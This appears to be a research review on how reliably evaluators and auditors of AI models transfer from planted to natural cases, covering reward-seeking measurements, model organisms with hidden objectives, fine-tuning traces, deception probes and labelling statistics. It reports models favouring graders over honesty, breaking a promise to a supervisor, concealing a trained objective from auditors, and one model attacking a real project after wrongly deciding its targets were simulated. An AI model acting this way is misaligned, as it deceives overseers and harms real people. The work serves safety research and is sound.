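Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what models had learned about grading rather than changing the prompt. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model further on invented articles, papers and textbooks written as if some claim were true. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which graders reward one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.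 The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use the first style. If the first copy used it in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The gap tended to grow during a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The researchers then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for the task. Whether a checkpoint from late in training kept the promise depended largely on which behaviour graders reward, according to the documents. This mattered much less for an early checkpoint.

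An honesty test given to the late checkpoint would therefore partly measure what the model has learned about honesty tests. A developer could collect many honest answers and still not know how the model behaves when it has no reason to expect its honesty to be graded. These were unfinished models from a run focused on capabilities, so the size of the effect may be different in released models.

Models also make the opposite mistake of treating real situations as tests. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly,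 that an attack would harm real people.

A lenient reviewer might discard a run of bad behaviour in a planted task if the model's reasoning includes the claim that nobody is real, since there was apparently no intent to harm. In this incident, that rule would also have discarded behaviour aimed at real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such runs as important evidence of a fault. Good behaviour accompanied by the same reasoning needs more caution, because a model may behave well only when it expects a test.

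### A model with a planted objective

Researchers can plant the misbehaviour itself instead of constructing a task. They train a model to have a known fault, then ask auditors who haven't been told about the fault to find it. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in place of humans.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described an auditing game of this kind at Anthropic. They invented 52 faults in the reward models that developers use for training. One was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. They trained a language model on synthetic documents describing these faults, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. They intended the model to learn to do whatever reward models rate highly, even when it has information that users would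 not want this.

Here the construction alone did not establish the label, because developers can train a model to behave in certain ways but have less control over the general objective it learns. The model might have learned 47 separate habits, including the one about chocolate, rather than a general objective. The researchers therefore checked the five faults they had held out and found that the model had begun to exploit those too. It also exploited new faults described only in a news article in its prompt. For example, when an article reported that reward models favour code blocks, the model put a needless code block in an answer about solar panels.

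The researchers also trained the model not to reveal its objective when questioned, then gave the model to four teams of auditors. Three teams had full access to the model and its training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not identify it.

All three successful teams found the small part of the training data that described the faults, an advantage that auditors of an ordinary model might lack. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, but Marks and colleagues found that a basic search of the data by meaning would have worked too. If a model developed the same objective by itself, its training data might contain no documents stating it, and its behaviour might come from many weak influences spread across that data. The game therefore shows that auditors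 can trace an objective to an explicit source, but it is weaker evidence that they could find an objective without one.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a public version from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B using the same documents. Instead of using reinforcement learning, they trained the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that exploited more faults. Their model also exploited the held-out faults. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers generalised less well, so the training method affected which fault the researchers had actually planted.

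Marks and colleagues used two indirect prompting methods, which elicited information about the faults in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from their model. In the Llama replication, both rates fell to nearly zero after training against disclosure. Sheshadri and colleagues still found an internal feature that was active when the replication exploited several quite different faults and when it processed the documents describing them. They found it with a sparse autoencoder built for the original Llama model. But they already knew the faults and did not run a new auditing game, so they are unsure whether the feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

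### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Planting a fault by training on a narrow subject leaves marks that have little to do with the fault. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for them by comparing models before and after such training. They gave both versions 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and recorded the internal activity at the first five positions. At each position j, they calculated the average difference

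δ_j = average of (h_after,j − h_before,j),

where h is a list of numbers describing the activity in a middle layer.

The difference reflected the model's training even though the text was unrelated to that training. When the researchers translated the difference into words, they got terms such as "Culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking, and "cat" for a model that had learned to favour cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Adding the difference back into a model as it wrote also pushed its answers towards the subject of its training.

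To see how much this reveals, the researchers gave the internal results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out how each of 33 models had been trained. With five chances to question the models, it identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of them. An agent without the internal results managed 39%, even with 50 chances. The first agent gave a largely accurate account of the details for 30% of models, compared with 1% for the second.

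Broad training, such as the training that turns a model into a chatbot, left little or no such trace. An auditing method that relies on these differences could therefore do very well on models with planted faults and find nothing in a model whose faults arose during ordinary training. Similarly, in the loop with a changed condition, an evaluator could learn to recognise the edit instead of the bug. The corresponding control would be a model narrowly trained on something harmless. If an auditing method flags that model in the same way, it is responding to the narrow training.

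Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. All the training documents share a subject, so the model can predict them better by always favouring that subject. When they removed the difference from the model's activity, its predictions got worse on the training documents but, in two of the three models they tested, better on ordinary text.

Mixing in unrelated text weakens the trace. One web document for every ten training documents reduced it substantially, and with equal numbers of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. But the models also learned the planted facts less firmly. This loss was clearest in Llama 3.2 1B, the model whose trace disappeared soonest. Anyone building a model organism may therefore have to plant a fault less firmly in order to hide it well.

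Planted knowledge can nevertheless be quite similar to ordinary knowledge inside a model. In *Believe It or Not* (October 2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues planted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B using synthetic documents and an equal amount of web text. They examined the model with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and many planted facts looked much like genuine knowledge. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, remained distinguishable and held up less well when challenged. How realistic a planted belief is therefore depends on its content as well as on the method of planting.

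### Probes trained on scripted responses

Developers can also use probes as monitors, for instance to detect deception while a model is answering. Natural examples of deception are rare and hard to confirm, so a developer might train the probe on the model's internal activity as it reads deceptive answers written in advance. These answers are known to be deceptive, but the model did not produce them. The probe therefore learns what the activity looks like when a model reads a lie, which may differ from the activity when it tells one.

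The choice of honest examples also matters, because if the lies are scripted and the honest answers are the model's own, a probe could separate them by detecting wording the model would be unlikely to use. Scripting both removes that shortcut, but the probe still learns from lies the model read rather than lies it produced. The small models trained on inserted arithmetic errors similarly caught far fewer of their own mistakes than inserted ones. This is a reason to test probes on responses the model produced itself, but it doesn't show that probes fail, because the result concerns written corrections.

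### Known labels for rare behaviour

The main argument for planting faults in models, as for planting mistakes in documents, is that researchers can then measure how many an auditor misses. When an auditor finds no hidden objective in an ordinary model, the auditor may have missed one or there may have been none to find. Sheshadri and colleagues report that methods developed during the auditing game later informed audits of production models.

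The grader gap shows how models with planted tendencies can support a measurement on ordinary models. Højmark and colleagues could not independently check how strongly o3's behaviour depended on grading, so they first tested the measurement on models with known tendencies. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, to favour the preferences of users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. Using the measurement on short programming tasks, they correctly identified the favoured party each time. They also tested a version that Redwood Research had independently trained to hack its rewards. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

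These checks show that the measurement responds to a strong, deliberately planted tendency. They can't establish that it would detect a weak one that arose during ordinary training. Encouragingly, the gap changed much less in a version of another model, Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had also trained and that had a weaker tendency to hack.

Builders of planted models can also respond to the criticism that their models are too easy to detect by training them to resist particular methods. The models in both versions of the auditing game were trained to resist questioning, for example. This makes the practice harder but not necessarily more realistic. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that deliberately training a model to conceal something may be unlike anything that happens to an ordinary model. Questioning failed on the Llama version, but it might reveal a natural fault that nobody trained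 a model to conceal. Three teams used the training data to find the objective in the original game, but such data might not help auditors find that natural fault.

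## Measuring and narrowing the gap with natural cases

Even an evaluator that does well on planted cases must be tested on natural ones to see whether it transfers. Natural cases are often plentiful but their labels are scarce, so it makes sense to start with comparisons that need no natural labels and save expert time for questions those comparisons don't resolve.

### Comparing the inputs

A developer can estimate how much planted inputs differ from natural ones by training a classifier to tell them apart and testing it on held-out inputs, as Ben-David and colleagues proposed. With equal numbers of each, 55% accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.1, and 75% implies at least 0.5, apart from sampling error.

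If a planted case is a damaged copy of a natural one, both should go in the training set or both in the held-back set. Otherwise the classifier may memorise the original and mistake the copy for it, which makes planted and natural cases look more alike than they are. The held-back set also has to be large enough to detect small differences. With 400 inputs, a classifier that only guesses will score between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time, so a score of 50% can't rule out a distance of about 0.1.

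A high classifier score doesn't prove that the evaluator will fail, because the evaluator may ignore the features the classifier uses. A developer can check by sorting the planted cases by how natural they look to the classifier. If the evaluator is right on 95% of all planted cases but only 70% of the most natural-looking tenth, the developer has a warning before anyone labels a natural case. McAleese and colleagues made a similar comparison with their inserted bugs.

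Some methods detect where data came from without being trained to. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political opinions and applied several methods for scoring how true a statement is. Some of these methods separated the mathematics from the politics instead.

Harmless edits show whether an evaluator is responding to the flaw or to the editing. Whoever planted the flaws, person or model, also makes edits of the same size and style that leave the work correct. Suppose the evaluator flags 90% of planted flaws, 5% of untouched work and 30% of harmlessly edited work. Editing alone then accounts for 25 of the 85 percentage points separating flawed from untouched work. In the study of formal mathematical statements, Claude edited only the flawed ones. Asking it to reword some correct ones too would have supplied this control. Harmlessly edited work, labelled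 "correct", is also useful in the training set because it makes signs of editing a poor clue to the label.

### What 400 natural labels can show

The next step is to draw natural cases at random and have experts label them. If the evaluator is right on 320 of 400 cases, its estimated accuracy is 80%, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02.

The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 4 percentage points. Halving it would take 1,600 cases. OpenAI's code reviewers took a median of fifty minutes per case, and at that rate even 400 cases would take about 330 hours.

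Prediction-powered inference can get a more precise estimate from such a sample by adding an inexpensive grader that makes some mistakes, such as a stronger language model. Suppose the grader labels 20,000 natural cases and experts label a random 400 of them. The evaluator agrees with the grader's labels on 86% of the full set. On the 400 cases, it agrees with the grader's labels 85% of the time but with the experts' labels only 79% of the time. The grader's labels therefore overstate the evaluator's accuracy by about six points, and subtracting these from 86% gives a corrected estimate of 80%.

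Let g be 1 when the evaluator's verdict matches the grader's label and 0 otherwise, and define e in the same way for the expert's label. With N cases in all and n labelled by experts, the estimate is the average of g over all N cases plus the average of e − g over the n. Its standard error is approximately

√(Var(g)/N + Var(e − g)/n).

When the grader disagrees with the experts on 10% of cases, the margin of error falls from 3.9 points to about 3.1, as if the experts had labelled more than 600 cases instead of 400. At 5% disagreement, the estimate is as precise as one from about 1,200 expert labels. At 20%, this simple estimate is worse than one from the expert labels alone, although some versions of the method avoid this by giving a poor grader less weight. The correction also requires the experts' cases to be a random sample of the cases of interest.

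### How often flaws occur

As flaws get rarer, a smaller share of an evaluator's alarms are right, even if its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. The table shows this drop for an evaluator that catches 90% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound work. If 2% of cases are flawed, then in every 1,000 cases it catches 18 of the 20 flawed ones but also flags 49 sound ones, so only about 27% of its alarms are right.

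| Share of cases flawed | Correct alarms per 10,000 cases | False alarms per 10,000 cases | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 0.4% | 36 | 498 | 7% |

A developer who knows how often flaws occur naturally can make this adjustment without labelling anything. But that frequency is hard to learn without labels. If 2% of natural cases were flawed, the evaluator would flag 6.7% of all natural cases. It would flag the same share if none were flawed and its false-alarm rate had risen from 5% to 6.7%.

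Rare flaws also make recall hard to measure. A random sample of 400 cases would contain about eight flawed ones, and an evaluator that never raised an alarm would be right 98% of the time. Sampling flagged and unflagged cases separately helps only in part. If an evaluator raised 360 correct alarms and 980 false ones in a set of 20,000 cases with 400 flaws, labelling 200 of the alarms would let us estimate the share that are correct to within about 6 percentage points.

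The other 18,660 cases would contain only 40 missed flaws, and a sample of 200 would probably include none of them. But finding none is also compatible with a rate of up to about 1.5%, or 280 missed flaws, which would make the evaluator's recall 56% instead of 90%. A small natural sample therefore measures false alarms much better than it measures missed flaws. Planted flaws remain the practical way to measure recall, though natural flaws may be harder to find.

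### Where natural labels come from

The easiest way to get natural labels is to run the policy on tasks that have an automatic checker, such as a test suite, and collect its failures. These errors arise naturally, but any that the checker misses are labelled "correct". If the policy fails on 10% of tasks and the checker accepts a fifth of those failures, about 2% of the answers labelled "correct" are wrong. The missed errors are likely to be similar to each other, so an evaluator trained on the labels can learn to accept them.

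Mathematicians and AI developers can also label an informal proof, one written in ordinary language, by producing a formal version that a proof assistant such as Lean can check. A successful check establishes that the formal theorem is true, but not that every step of the written argument is valid, because the formal version may fill a gap in it. An informal proof that lacks a formal version isn't necessarily wrong, so this method is better for finding correct examples than flawed ones.

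Flawed examples are often discovered only later. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal AI model. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two dependent papers.

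A sign error is easy to plant by changing a plus to a minus, but the two dependent papers would be harder to imitate. Such a paper can be sound line by line and still fail because it relies on a faulty result from elsewhere, so an evaluator that reads it alone may have no error to find. The three labels also stem from one mistake, so counting them as three independent errors would overstate the evidence. Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, the frequency in the last row of the table. The true share of flawed manuscripts may be higher, since this figure counts only problems that came to light within a day.

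Later events can provide labels for judgements as well as for proofs. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six language models write research proposals from a snapshot of the literature frozen at 2025, and scored how closely the proposals matched what the same research communities published in 2026. The experiments covered four research areas and more than 90,000 proposals. The models took up the communities' tasks and methods but rarely proposed the concrete approaches that researchers went on to pursue.

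These labels record what researchers did, which may differ from what was worth doing, so a good idea that nobody took up counts as a miss. In a blinded expert review meant to check for this, the proposals whose ideas no human paper shared did worst. That suggests most of them were weak ideas rather than overlooked good ones, though the reviewers may have undervalued unfamiliar ideas.

### Expert judgement

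When a judgement has neither a checker nor an outcome that arrives in time, the labels have to come from experts. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and nobody had decided in advance which were good, so these are natural cases that were labelled afterwards.

Four researchers scored the proposals for each research question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before discussion, the researchers' estimated agreement was 53%, barely better than chance. After discussion, it was 68% for preferences they held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

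To estimate that figure, they drew one score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion pair, so the two scores may have come from different people. Agreement was 83% when the same outside researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 of the 92 pairs had such a researcher.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs. The margin of error is about 10 points, so this result is hard to distinguish from guessing, but the gap to the human figure is probably real. On 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, Fable 5's agreement rose to 69%. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

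Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. The benchmark has too few pairs to rank models reliably.

Filtering for expert agreement makes the labels in *TASTE* more consistent, but it also removes the close calls that make up much of project selection. Experts may also agree because they share a mistaken view. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A low score therefore doesn't show whether a model's judgement is poor or merely different from the experts'.

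### Training on the policy's own errors

If an evaluator misses natural errors because it was trained only on planted ones, an obvious remedy is to train it on the policy's own outputs. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) remark that a verifier's accuracy probably depends on how much the text differs from the verifier's training data. They study verifiers that judge whether an unfinished answer can still be completed correctly.

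Judging an answer early can save many calls to the model. In one example, a model writes random strings of zeros and ones, and only the string of all zeros is correct. For strings of 20 digits, writing whole strings until one passes takes about 21 million calls on average, compared with 40 when a perfect verifier checks each digit as it appears.

But a verifier used this way changes the text it will have to judge. When it rejects a partial answer, the method that Botta and colleagues recommend erases the last few tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model write them again. The result may be text the model would seldom write unaided. To limit this, they have the model fill the erased positions with its most likely tokens. Some text could still be unfamiliar to a verifier trained only on the model's unassisted answers, so it is safer to train the verifier on answers that it and the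 model produced together, and to collect new ones when either changes.

The policy's own errors can also be slow to collect. If it fails on 1% of tasks, gathering 1,000 errors takes 100,000 attempts. If the labels come from an automatic checker, the training set covers only tasks the checker can grade. An evaluator trained on a policy's real mistakes in mathematics may judge the policy's advice no better than one trained on planted mistakes. The error-injection study makes this remedy attractive but did not test it. A fair test would train one evaluator on planted examples and another on the same number of natural examples, then compare them on natural cases that neither had seen.

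### Mixing natural and planted cases

A small sample of natural cases can measure an evaluator's natural accuracy better than any number of planted ones. Suppose an evaluator is right on 88% of planted cases and 80% of natural ones. The planted figure overestimates natural accuracy by 8 points, however many planted cases are used. A sample of 25 natural cases has a standard error of 8 points, so it is about as accurate an estimate. With 400 natural cases, the standard error is 2 points, and the best weighted average of the two figures gives the natural sample about 94% of the weight.

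Planted cases can still help with training, which usually takes far more examples than measurement. OpenAI's critics did much better when their training included inserted bugs than when they trained only on unmodified code. A reasonable approach is to use planted cases to teach the basic skill, then natural ones to adjust the evaluator and set the score at which it flags a problem.

Mixing planted and natural cases can introduce a new shortcut. If half the planted cases are flawed but only 2% of the natural ones are, a case's origin helps predict its label. An evaluator that can recognise the origin may learn to pass almost anything that looks natural. Giving both sources the same proportion of flaws, or weighting the natural flaws more heavily in training, removes this clue.

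Natural labels used for training can't be reused for testing, because the evaluator may have memorized those cases. Splitting 400 labels evenly between training and testing widens the margin of error on the measured accuracy from about 4 percentage points to 5.5.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

In easy-to-hard generalisation, developers train a model on easy tasks that people can label reliably and hope that what it learns also works on hard tasks, so that those need no labels. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested this approach alongside unsupervised elicitation, which is meant to draw out what a model knows without any correct labels.

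For the easy-to-hard method, the researchers trained a linear probe on a Llama 3.1 model's internal activity as it processed labelled statements that one number is larger than another. They then applied the probe to mathematics solutions, political statements, online comments and computer commands. The unsupervised methods used only unlabelled examples of the hard task. One of them, contrast-consistent search, looks for a pattern of activity that gives a claim and its denial opposite scores. All the hard tasks had known labels, but the researchers used them only to score results and in comparison methods meant to show the best achievable result.

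One set of tests added a distracting feature. Each mathematics question had a correct and an incorrect solution, and the researchers altered one of the two at random. When the prompt included a character who agreed with the altered solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suspect the character's agreement lowered accuracy more because it stands out more inside the model.

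The same problem arose with features that were already in the data. When the prompt asked whether statements by politicians and other public statements were factually correct, the easy-to-hard probe and nearly every other method tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods tracked toxicity at least as well as explicitness. A probe trained on number comparisons has little chance to learn that politics is irrelevant to truth, because none of its training examples is political.

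Easy-to-hard training did best when flaws were rare. Each method ranked sequences of computer commands, and its score was the chance that it would rank a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. When 99% or 100% of the unlabelled training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe didn't use those sequences, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version, although contrast-consistent search could reach 0.75 with the smaller model when the training set was balanced. Two models are too few to establish that larger ones transfer better.

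Canavan and colleagues also checked whether the methods were less confident when a question had no definite answer. They mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, which should receive middling scores, and measured how much of the spread in scores came from the mathematics. A figure of 50% would mean that a method was equally confident about both. Every easy-to-hard and unsupervised method stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematics solutions well. The blog version, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), describes a method that ended up treating every politically liberal answer as correct.

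Combining easy labels with unlabelled hard tasks and averaging many probes each helped in some tests, but no method worked reliably. The study covered only prompts and probes. A fully trained evaluator might transfer better from easy tasks, especially if those tasks were more varied than number comparisons.

### When no natural label is available

Canavan and colleagues warn that in real use, where nobody has labels for the hard tasks, failures like these could stay hidden until they did serious damage. Hard tasks without labels are common in AI safety. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) note that much of the work needed to manage risks from AI lacks practical empirical feedback and depends on the kinds of argument found in philosophy.

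A developer in this position can still compare inputs and test harmless edits. The developer can also leave one method of planting flaws out of training and test the evaluator on it. For example, an evaluator could train on bugs that contractors inserted and then be tested on misread requests, where a model has written a good solution to a slightly different task. If recall falls from 90% on the inserted bugs to 50% on the misread requests, there is little reason to expect better recall on natural flaws. If it stays at 90%, the evaluator has learned something that doesn't depend on one method of planting, but it may still miss a kind of flaw that nobody thought to plant.

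Canavan and colleagues recommend testing methods on labelled datasets that share the main difficulties of the real task, such as rare flaws or a distracting feature. These tests can expose a weak method in advance, but a method that passes may still fail on the real task because of difficulties the datasets didn't include.

No such check tests whether natural cases follow the same labelling rule as planted ones. Even testable learning, which can reject unfamiliar inputs, has to assume that one rule works well on both. For a proposal about the risks of AI systems that don't yet exist, the experts who would check that assumption are often those whose judgement shaped the planted labels, so a mistake they share would appear in both the labels and the check.
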